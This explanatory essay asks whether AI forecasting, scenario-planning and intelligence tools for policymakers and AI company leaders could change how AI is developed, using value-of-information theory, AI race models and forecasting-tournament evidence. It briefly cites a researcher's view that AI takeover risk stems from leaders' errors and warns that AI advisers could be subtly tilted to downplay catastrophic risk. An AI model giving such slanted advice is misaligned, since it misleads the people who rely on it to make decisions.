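# Better reasoning tools for policymakers and AI company leaders: can they change how AI is developed?

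## The claim and the steps it depends on

In the mid-2020s a small group of researchers and funders, most of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI, began to argue for giving better reasoning tools to the few people who steer AI development. These people are heads of government, ministers, senior officials, legislators and the leaders of AI companies. A reasoning tool is software or a procedure that helps people forecast, analyse or deliberate but leaves the decision to them. Supporters often call the field "AI for epistemics" because they expect AI to power most of the tools and use "epistemics" to mean how people work out what is true. The question of whether such help makes a difference is much older than AI. For decades, intelligence agencies have briefed presidents and argued over whether the briefings made any difference.

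Anyone overseeing the deployment of advanced AI will have to judge how likely a system is to pursue goals its makers did not intend and how its release would affect the economy. Todd (2024), in *The most interesting startup idea I’ve seen recently*, argued that making such decisions "a little bit better could therefore be worth a huge amount", especially if a century of technological progress arrived in under five years. He suggested first building a tool for ordinary commercial problems, such as those in finance, and then offering political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using it for other questions when a major decision about AI regulation suddenly came up.

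Lukas Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing control comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want that outcome and underestimate its likelihood. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he wrote that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable beliefs about the risk. This is one researcher's subjective estimate of the effect of reasonable beliefs, and it does not cover how a tool would bring them about.

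### Six links

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which someone expects an activity to produce a result. Todd and Finnveden leave much of theirs implicit. Spelled out, it has six:

1. Someone builds the tool.
2. The tool improves judgement.
3. The tool, or its output, reaches a key decision-maker.
4. The decision-maker believes it.
5. The decision changes.
6. The changed decision alters AI development.

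A forum post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, summarises the whole chain. AI systems analyse policy and run simulations, trustworthy AI advisers flag an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) as dangerous, and then "humanity could coordinate around that advice". That last step requires people to believe the advice and decide to act on it, and their decisions to change how AI is developed.

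Suppose the tool exists, and give each of the five later links an even chance. The chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 percent, even though each step may seem plausible on its own. But the multiplication is correct only if each 50 percent already assumes that the earlier links held, and people rarely estimate that way. They ask how often ministers believe forecasts in general, instead of how often a minister believes a forecast she asked for, from a tool with a good record.

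The difference can be large. Suppose half of all government offices are receptive, with a minister who wants forecasts and staff who can read them, and each link holds 90 percent of the time in those offices but 10 percent of the time in the rest. Every link still averages 50 percent across all offices, but the chance of completing the chain is nearly 30 percent, because receptive offices complete it 59 percent of the time and the others almost never do. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that people adopt tools they trust and that tools gain trust as they become widely adopted, which is a reason to expect some clustering of this kind.

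Dependence between the steps can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a leader receives 100 forecasts, of which 50 fit what she already meant to do and 50 contradict it. She believes all the welcome ones and five of the unwelcome ones. She therefore believes 55 percent of the forecasts, but only five of those she believes could change her course. The arithmetic doesn't show which pattern is closer to real governments. A low probability also doesn't show that the tools are not worth building, since Todd's argument rests on the size of the stakes.

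### Building the tools sooner

Most of the proponents' effort has gone into the first step. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) makes the fullest case for speeding up AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and philosophical reasoning, which it calls "epistemic applications". It groups these with tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation, and tools against particular dangers, such as automated safety research.

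They argue that at a time of rapid progress, a few months could decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to address. They concede that market forces will produce most valuable AI applications fairly soon after the technology allows, and that it is hard to imagine anyone bringing one forward by decades. The gain might be weeks or months for commercially obvious products, and many months or even years for tools with weak commercial demand. They add that a team can speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one often requires agreement among many parties.

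They propose four ways of doing it. Developers can collect specialised data and write tests that reward good performance. They can also build better software around existing models. Supporters can persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on these applications. Others can work on obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as clumsy interfaces, privacy worries, the lack of a trusted brand, and institutions unprepared to adopt anything quickly. Only this last kind of work directly affects whether a tool reaches a minister and whether the minister believes it.

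Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think around 30 percent of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should make this area a focus now. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a 2025 career guide that draws extensively on their paper, is less enthusiastic. It recommends that perhaps a few hundred people work in the area, and warns that some of the work will probably have very little impact and some could do harm. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the researchers themselves acknowledge that the market may do the same work anyway, that the next generation of models may make it obsolete, and that some applications could hasten advanced AI. To address this, they propose choosing tools the market neglects and aiming for a boost at a crucial moment, even if the boost is brief. This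 approach depends a good deal on guessing when that moment will be.

### What the tools would do

A year later came a more concrete picture. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools for what it calls strategic awareness.

With automated forecasting, a user would type a question such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" The system would break it into narrower questions with checkable answers, look up how often similar things had happened before, search for relevant news, and return probabilities. It would also explain how the questions it answered might differ from the one the user had in mind. Forethought aims to make such a system as accurate as a superforecaster, someone in roughly the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament, and as easy to use as a web search.

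Automated scenario planning explores what might happen if someone acts. The user describes a situation and a proposed intervention. The system identifies the main actors, simulates their decisions in turn as in a role-playing game, and has a "game master" model judge the results. After hundreds of runs, it reports the common outcomes and the points where small changes altered the result. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and that a systematic bias in the game master would distort everything that depends on its judgments.

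The third tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. A reader could select a reported action or statement, such as one by a company, and get a short account of the likely incentives behind it, based on financial disclosures, past behaviour and stated positions. The system could also use private data, but Forethought expects anyone with access to such data to have a big advantage, and notes that people often hide the most in the cases where this analysis would be most valuable. Making this analysis easier would also give them more reason to reveal things selectively. Plausible theories about motives are easy to generate, and a tool could easily present them with more confidence than they deserve.

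Forecasting is the easiest of the three to test, because forecasters can state numerical probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. A single miss proves little, because even a calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions fail about three times in ten. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

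Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to a law passing by June, and it passes. She gives 60 percent to a company delaying a model, and the company releases it on time. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Her Brier score is their average, 0.20, and lower is better. She did only slightly better than if she had answered 50 percent to everything, which would have scored 0.25. Some studies add the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, which doubles every figure. US intelligence researchers used Brier scores to rate entrants in the ACE tournament, a forecasting contest that began in 2011.

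Good calibration alone can be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, who says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, is also perfectly calibrated, and these forecasts do help. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.09 (lower is better).

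All this depends on questions whose outcomes become known. Finnveden points out that for forecasts of more than about a year, developers will have no record of outcomes to train on and will have to rely on human feedback about which kinds of argument held up over shorter periods. Forethought adds that current language models are inconsistently calibrated, and that past frequencies help least on some of the questions that matter most. A leader deciding what to do about an unprecedented AI system faces that sort of question, so a good Brier score on elections and commodity prices is only indirect evidence that the tool will help her.

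Scenario planning raises a different problem. In response to the sketches in Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of the practice objected that its main value often comes from getting the relevant people together to think about the future for a while. It is unclear how often anyone reads the resulting report. If the exercise is automated, senior people may lose the skill of imagining futures, feel more distant from future generations, and consider only the four options the computer offers. The commenter cited the UK civil service, where many policymakers and analysts are trained in these techniques.

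This is a practitioner's testimony, not backed by a study, and the commenter didn't call any of these problems fatal. But it fits awkwardly with the six links, because if the benefit comes from taking part, a leader has to take part herself and there is no finished product to give her afterwards. Forethought suggests working with existing scenario planners to find out which pieces are worth automating. Much of the objection would not apply to a system that runs the game while officials play it, though it would still apply to one that gives them a summary.

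### From the tool to the decision

It is easy to confuse uptake, use and influence when claiming success at this stage. Uptake means that an organisation adopts the tool, use means that someone consults its output, and influence means that a decision differs because of it.

Suppose a technology minister's department buys a forecasting service. This counts as uptake, even if nobody in the department ever logs in. Before a meeting on a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents, an adviser adds one of the service's forecasts to the minister's briefing, which gives a 70 percent chance of a serious incident within 18 months. The forecast is used when she reads it and asks where the number came from. It has influence if it leads her to introduce the bill this spring instead of next year, as she had planned. If she had already meant to introduce it this spring and quoted the 70 percent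 in her speech because it sounded good, the forecast would have been visibly used but had no influence. A forecast can also have influence that outsiders don't see, such as when it keeps a minister from dropping a bill she was about to drop.

Influence is therefore a claim about what she would have done without the forecast, which nobody can observe. Uptake and use are much easier to count. Even if the forecast did influence her, the last step is for the new law to change what AI companies do. Better beliefs may not be enough for that if, for example, the companies are in a race and each expects its rivals to press on regardless.

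Proponents know that adoption is a weak point. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes forecasting outside gambling as a niche activity with little connection to most decisions. Finnveden accepts that forecasting has not "taken off" among humans and guesses that AI versions will spread more easily, though he would first improve them outside government, where he expects less friction. In a podcast conversation about the 2025 paper, Vaintrob returned several times to her worry about adoption, and suggested building for specific decision-makers or improving systems that people already use. Forethought observes that even a tool that is good for an organisation as a whole needs a champion, a particular person inside who wants it enough to stake reputation and resources on it.

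People may also trust the tools too much. Forethought warns that they will then make badly calibrated decisions, so developers should publish where their systems perform poorly. An early, mediocre tool might also become so trusted that better ones could not replace it. Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that many of the companies that build AI advisers would have a strong incentive to tilt the advice subtly against concern about catastrophic risk. Leaders who believed that advice would make worse decisions because of it.

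### A few leaders or everyone

Todd's free tool for political leaders is meant for a handful of people. Finnveden likewise wants to impress frontier AI companies and governments early, because they will have first access to the strongest models and he especially wants their decisions to be well informed. Targeting decision-makers directly has an obvious danger, because better foresight helps people get what they want, including those who want to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

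In its 2026 sketches, Forethought favours broad distribution. It thinks the tools are most likely to be beneficial if many people have them, because widely shared analysis makes it harder to manipulate a story or exploit an information advantage. It worries about users scheming at others' expense, and about a spiral in which those who can afford the most computing power buy the best foresight and use it to get further ahead. In response to the general worry about misuse, 80,000 Hours guesses that genuinely malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed coordination. Its guide also recommends wide access, while equipping key institutions. Finnveden wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful versions at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

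Wide access may come slowly. Forethought expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may need large computing budgets and a lot of the user's time. The public would benefit indirectly, through better journalism or forecasts inside search engines.

If a tool is broadly distributed, it can also affect a decision without persuading the person who makes it, because a leader who ignores a forecast may still have to answer to legislators, reporters and voters who have read it. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*, a short forum note on the concentration of power, similarly argues that people who correctly understand their own interests are hard to recruit into a majority for dismantling democratic checks. But it adds that an executive with enough power could present the public with a fait accompli, however well the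 public understood what was happening.

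## What theory says information can change

How much a forecast can matter to a leader's decision depends on how good the forecast is and what she stands to gain or lose. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) showed how to quantify this. He complained that the standard mathematical theory of communication considers only probabilities, when decision-makers must also consider consequences. By that theory's measure, news that you have lost everything on the stock market is as informative as news that there is whale steak for supper, if the two were equally likely.

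His method compares two expected payoffs. The value of information is the best a decision-maker can expect if she chooses after seeing a signal, averaged over all the signals she might see, minus the best she can expect if she chooses without one:

value of information = E[max E(u | a, s)] − max E(u | a)

Here a is an action, s is a signal such as a forecast, and u is her payoff. Each maximum is over the actions open to her, and the outer E averages over the signals.

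### One leader deciding alone

Suppose the head of an AI company has to decide whether to release a new system. Releasing it gains her 10 if it is safe and loses her 50 if it isn't. Pausing gives her 0. If she thinks the probability that it is unsafe is p, her expected payoff from releasing it is 10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p, or 10 − 60p. Releasing is therefore her better choice if p is below one in six, or about 17 percent, and pausing is better if p is above that.

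Suppose she first thinks the risk is 2 percent, so going ahead is worth 8.8. Then a forecast convinces her that it is 10 percent. Going ahead is now worth only 4, but that is still better than 0, so she releases the system. The forecast had no value for her decision, even though she believed it completely and it raised her estimate fivefold. If she had started at 10 percent and the forecast had moved her to 20, going ahead would have been worth −2 and she would have paused.

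The formula averages over the possible forecasts because nobody knows in advance which one will come. Suppose a leader who starts at 10 percent is about to get a forecast of either 5 or 20 percent. If she has no reason to think it biased, the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10 percent, so she should expect to see 20 percent a third of the time. In that case she would pause and get 0. The other two-thirds of the time she would go ahead and expect 7. Her average is about 4.7, compared with 4 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth about 0.7.

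Suppose a leader starts at 2 percent and has a tool that will return either 1 or 10 percent. She goes ahead in both cases, so a calibrated tool of this kind would have no value to her, even though it would slightly improve her Brier score.

Howard's limiting case is a clairvoyant who always knows the answer. In this example, the clairvoyant would be worth 5 to the leader who starts at 10 percent and 1 to the leader who starts at 2 percent, and no forecasting tool could be worth more. Even the confident leader can gain from information, but only from evidence strong enough to raise her estimate above one in six.

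Health researchers use the same calculation to decide which studies are worth doing. In an example from *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a policy goes ahead if people expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes. A study that cut the estimate from 900 to 600 would not change the decision.

Information can't have a negative expected value for someone deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, which applies the same mathematics to organisms gathering information, also shows that the value is exactly zero when, roughly, one fixed response would do as well on average as a separate response to each observation. Both results assume that the decision-maker reads the signal correctly. If the true risk is 10 percent and a badly calibrated tool leads her to believe it is 20, she pauses and gives up an expected 4.

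The formula also depends on which actions are open to her. If investors or rivals have made pausing impossible, she has only one action left, and no forecast can be worth anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that tests to track whether AI systems are becoming too dangerous for current safety methods are of little use if nobody can stop an unsafe system from being developed or released.

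A leader's risk threshold depends on her own stakes. It equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so someone who would gain 10 or lose 10 should go ahead at any risk below 50 percent. Two leaders with different stakes can therefore both believe a forecast of 20 percent risk and make opposite decisions.

The value of information also depends on what it is about. Howard imagined a company bidding for a contract. It doesn't know what the work will cost (anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely) or what the lowest competing bid will be (anything from 0 to 2). Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to that. Learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, which is 27 times as much, although the rival's bid is only twice as uncertain. The company can do more with knowledge of the rival's bid because that bid determines what the company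 must offer to win.

### Two companies in a race

An AI company with a close competitor is more like the bidder. Suppose two companies must each choose to race or pause. If both race or both pause, each gets a prize worth 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. Each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if both race, 18 percent if only one races, and 2 percent if neither does.

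Each company's expected payoff is its prize minus its expected loss. If both race, for example, each gets 5 − 0.20 × 100 = −15. The table's right-hand column gives the payoffs when expected losses are a tenth as large.

| What happens | Payoff with the full expected loss | Payoff with a tenth of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | +3 | +4.8 |
| This company races alone | −8 | +8.2 |
| This company pauses alone | −18 | −1.8 |
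| Both race | −15 | +3 |

With the full loss, a company does better to pause if its rival pauses (3 rather than −8) and to race if its rival races (−15 rather than −18). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies like mutual restraint best, but each will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, it must think the chance of its rival pausing is above 3 in 14, or about 21 percent.

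The required confidence rises quickly if losing the race is worse than this. Suppose a company that pauses alone loses a further 10, perhaps because it goes bankrupt or fears what its rival would do with the technology. Pausing then makes sense only if the company thinks its rival is at least 54 percent likely to pause too.

The leader can have an accurate forecast of the overall danger here and still not know how much her own pause would reduce it. If she expects her rival to race, pausing lowers the risk only from 20 to 18 percent. That reduction is worth 2 to her, but she would give up a prize worth 5. For pausing alone to be worthwhile, she would have to believe that all the risks were more than two and a half times as high, with at least an even chance of catastrophe if both race.

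The example also assumes that a joint pause makes everyone much safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause delays the danger of training the next model, but the danger from existing models continues. If existing models carried a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, the chance over a year would be about 11 percent. If most of the danger came from existing models, a leader deciding whether to pause would need a forecast of what would happen during the pause.

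### Information or incentives

Suppose the companies' leaders underestimate every risk tenfold. They think the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both race, 1.8 percent if one does and 0.2 percent if neither does. The right-hand column shows the payoffs they perceive. Racing looks better to each company whatever its rival does, because 8.2 beats 4.8 if the rival pauses and 3 beats −1.8 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and expect 3, although both would prefer the 4.8 they expect from pausing together. Under the true risks, each company's expected payoff when both race is −15.

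Suppose instead that the leaders know the true risks, but each would lose only 10 in a catastrophe because most of the harm would fall on other people. A 20 percent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 2, the same as a 2 percent chance of losing 100. Every payoff in the right-hand column therefore stays the same, and the leaders act as they did before.

An outside observer therefore can't tell from the fact that two companies are racing whether their leaders lack information or lack a reason to care. Leaders who know the risks and would bear the full loss may also race because they don't trust each other. To separate these cases, the observer would have to find out how likely the leaders really think the risks are, or see what they do when new evidence changes their estimates. Public statements are only weak evidence, because a leader may want regulators or investors to think she is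 more worried, or less worried, than she is.

Leaders who underestimate the risk need a forecast that they believe and that raises their estimate enough. In this example, a joint pause becomes stable once both leaders estimate the risks at five-sixteenths (about 31 percent) or more of their true level, so a forecast that moved them from a tenth to a quarter would change nothing. A forecast also adds nothing for leaders who know the risks but whose private loss would be only 10. Something else, such as a liability law, would have to raise that loss above about 31.

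The two problems can also occur together, and then correcting beliefs is sometimes enough. If leaders would lose 50 from a catastrophe and believe the risk is half what it really is, they act on a quarter of the full expected loss, so they race. Once convinced of the true risk, they act on half the full expected loss, and a joint pause becomes stable. But if they would lose only 25, the same correction raises the share they act on from an eighth to a quarter, and they still race. Proponents who expect reasonable beliefs to make a large difference are implicitly assuming that most leaders' private losses are big enough for accurate beliefs to make a joint pause stable.

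### What each company must know about the other

In the earlier example of companies that would bear the full loss, suppose that both leaders at first underestimate the risks tenfold. A forecaster then briefs each leader privately and corrects the error. Each now wants to pause if the other does, but neither knows that the other has been briefed. Each therefore thinks the other still believes the low figures and will race no matter what, so both race despite having accurate beliefs about the danger.

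Telling her that her rival has had the briefing may not be enough. If she suspects that he doesn't know about hers, she will expect him to race in self-defence, and she will race too. Restraint is easiest if the danger is common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. A forecast that everyone reads in public comes much closer to this than two confidential briefings. Private tools for a few leaders could therefore improve each leader's judgement without changing the race. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that trusted AI forecasters could "align expectations between parties". In this example, that requires each company to know that the other trusts the forecaster.

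Even when the risks are common knowledge, a race between two companies remains stable because neither gains by stopping alone. Each leader lacks evidence about what her rival is doing. In the assurance game, an inspector who could credibly report that the rival had stopped training would be enough to end the race without any threat of punishment, because a company that believed the report would pause in its own interest.

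Verification helps much less in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that learns for certain that its rival has paused would still rather race and get 8.2 than pause and get 4.8. The agreement would hold only if someone could impose a penalty of more than 3.4 for breaking it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for AI tools to verify treaties in cases where every party would be happy with the deal if it trusted the others to comply. Those cases are assurance games, and companies are in one only if their leaders already take the danger seriously and expect to bear enough of it themselves.

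### Races in which knowledge adds danger

In all these examples, better information never harms a leader who reads it correctly. But when everyone in a race learns something at the same time, it can leave all of them worse off. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity towards the winner if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. At an enmity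 of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety the teams choose in three situations. Putting two teams into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
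| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows whether it is ahead or behind, because then no team can tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones cut corners. With an enmity of 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, so a team with capability near zero takes almost no precautions. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which limits the added danger.

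When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, the safety level equals that lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. As capability comes to matter more than risk-taking, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rare much faster, so public knowledge ends up more dangerous than private knowledge in the first column. In the second column, with less enmity and a smaller range of capability, private knowledge ends up more dangerous.

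Teams in this model learn about capabilities, but they already know exactly how likely a disaster is at every level of safety. What Armstrong and colleagues call the "curse of too much information" therefore gives no reason to avoid telling leaders how dangerous a system is. It is much more relevant to a tool that helps one company work out how far along another is, as automated open-source intelligence could. A company that secretly learned its rival's position could expect only to benefit, like Howard's bidder. If both companies have the tool and know that they both have it, the model implies that both may be less safe.

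The kind of ignorance that is safest in theory is also hard to restore. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies that release models and publish their test scores are now far from it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the earlier model's strong assumption that the top scorer always wins. It models two states instead of several teams, and luck can let the weaker one win. How much luck matters depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. If one state leads by d in capability minus safety, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)). A lead of 0.5 gives it a 62 percent chance when m is 1 and 99 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance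 of winning approaches the certainty assumed in the earlier model.

Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. But public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, because two evenly matched rivals have little reason to cut corners when doing so barely affects who wins. If one of two level rivals lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by a quarter of a percentage point when decisiveness (m) is 1 and by two and a half points when it is 10. In the plotted case, which has high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge once decisiveness exceeds about 6.

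Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately concluded that the United States was far behind. By 1961 it was clear that the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But their own figures show the American arsenal growing from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after the Americans had learned the truth. It is hard to blame that growth on ignorance of Soviet capability. The danger also came more from the size of the arsenals than from skipped precautions, so the case fits the model only loosely.

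Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the atomic bomb is more troubling for anyone who wants to improve technology forecasts. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the United States could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race becoming more decisive as the science became clearer. The war could explain much of the same behaviour. But if they are right, an accurate forecast that a few more months of effort will decide an AI race could lead the companies to cut corners on safety.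 They warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could have the same effect.

They also consider what happens if the loser's experiments are dangerous too, as they would be if every AI company tested powerful systems along the way. Each state's caution then slows it down just as much but reduces only part of the danger. If the loser contributes as much to the danger as the winner, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner created danger. The exception is a race so safe that both were already taking every precaution.

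Both models leave out bargaining, where knowledge of capabilities may help most. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. *The IAEA Solution*, a later model of technology races, describes pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but to agree on one, each side needs a fair idea of who is ahead and by how much.

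## Tests of forecasting accuracy

A forecast can help a leader only if it is better than what she would have believed without it. The largest test of whether any method produces such forecasts began in 2011, when IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, opened the ACE tournament. Five university-based teams competed over four years to give the most accurate probabilities for questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. The agencies posed 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

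Each team recruited its own volunteers and could collect and combine their estimates however it liked. IARPA scored the combined forecasts with the Brier score, day by day. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86 percent of the time, the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. They beat the simple average of the project's control group by 60 percent and the rival teams by 40 percent.

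Tetlock had earlier collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts and found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models. But he had promised them anonymity and gave them no prize for accuracy, so his study showed how well experts usually forecast. ACE tested how well people can forecast when they are trying to win.

### What made forecasters better

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the Good Judgment Project ran during the tournament. The first year began with 2,246 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and received a flat payment regardless of accuracy. The project randomly assigned some to work alone, some to work alone but see others' forecasts, and some to join teams that shared news and argued on a website. Others traded in a prediction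 market, where the price of a bet indicates the probability of an event. Some participants also took a 45-minute online course in probability.

In the second year, the project put 60 superforecasters, its best performers from the first year, into five teams of their own. These are the average Brier scores for that year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
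|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

ACE used the doubled version of the score, in which answering 50 percent to every question earns 0.5. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave 52 percent to the outcome that happened would score 0.46, and one who always gave 81 percent would score 0.07.

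The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. A leader who has to act early may care more about this early accuracy than about the final score. People chose which questions to answer, so the raw averages are only a rough guide. But the benefits of training and teamwork remained when Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question.

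The short course had a modest effect. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that it reduced Brier scores by 6 to 12 percent across all four years. In the final year, it lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.35, which is about the same as assigning a probability of 58 percent instead of 56 percent to what happened.

Much of the course was about base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2002, when US intelligence agencies were highly confident that it had weapons of mass destruction. About 17 percent of countries in the Middle East had such weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts had good reason to go well above 17 percent, but starting there might have made them ask whether their evidence justified near certainty. In the fourth year, trained forecasters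 could tick a box to show which of the course's principles they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past cases were the most accurate, though forecasters reported doing this in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. This is a correlation, and comparisons may be easier to find for easier questions.

If the superforecasters had only been lucky in their first year, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the second, and it didn't. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question when members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters without elite teammates and the title "superforecaster", so nobody knows how much of the later advantage came from talent and how much from effort or teammates. A government hoping to copy the result would probably need people willing to keep revising the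 same forecast for months.

### What the algorithm added

The largest gain in accuracy came from the statistical method the project used to combine forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruits, training and a more engaging way of working with improvements of roughly 10 percent each, and the statistical method with a further 35 percent over a simple average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

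The best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters than others and discounted old forecasts. It then "extremized" the result by pushing it away from 50 percent. A simple formula for this is pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where p is the combined probability and a is a number above 1. If a is 2, a combined forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent.

Suppose five analysts each know a different fact, and each fact alone justifies a forecast of 70 percent. Someone who knew all five facts would be more confident, so the group's average of 70 percent is too cautious. But if all five had learned the same fact from one newspaper article, raising their average to 84 percent would be a mistake. The right value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the project could estimate it from its hundreds of resolved questions.

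This gain in accuracy requires a group of people who state their forecasts as numbers, and a record of how accurate their forecasts were, so a leader can't get it by taking a course or becoming more open-minded. Most government analysts don't work this way.

### Comparisons with intelligence reports

While ACE was running, US intelligence agencies operated the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. It had thousands of members, and several hundred traded regularly, using points instead of money. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the accuracy of the market's forecasts with that of analysts' usual reports.

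Researchers took 41 well-regarded reports, each reflecting the consensus of analysts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for a prediction market. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts who had not written them read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.302 and the reports' by 0.416.

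The market had an advantage because its traders forecast weeks or months after the reports came out and knew what had happened since. If that explained its lead, the lead should have been largest on the questions with the longest delays, but it was 0.170 when the delay was 35 days or less and 0.017 when it was over 50. When the readers estimated again what each report implied, this time in light of later events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

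Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study may have measured the accuracy of the five readers more than that of the reports. The readers had to write down their own forecast before opening each report, and they were unlikely to forget it when estimating what the report implied. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and these estimates. Readers whose own forecasts were less accurate also extracted less accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, though this is based on only five people.

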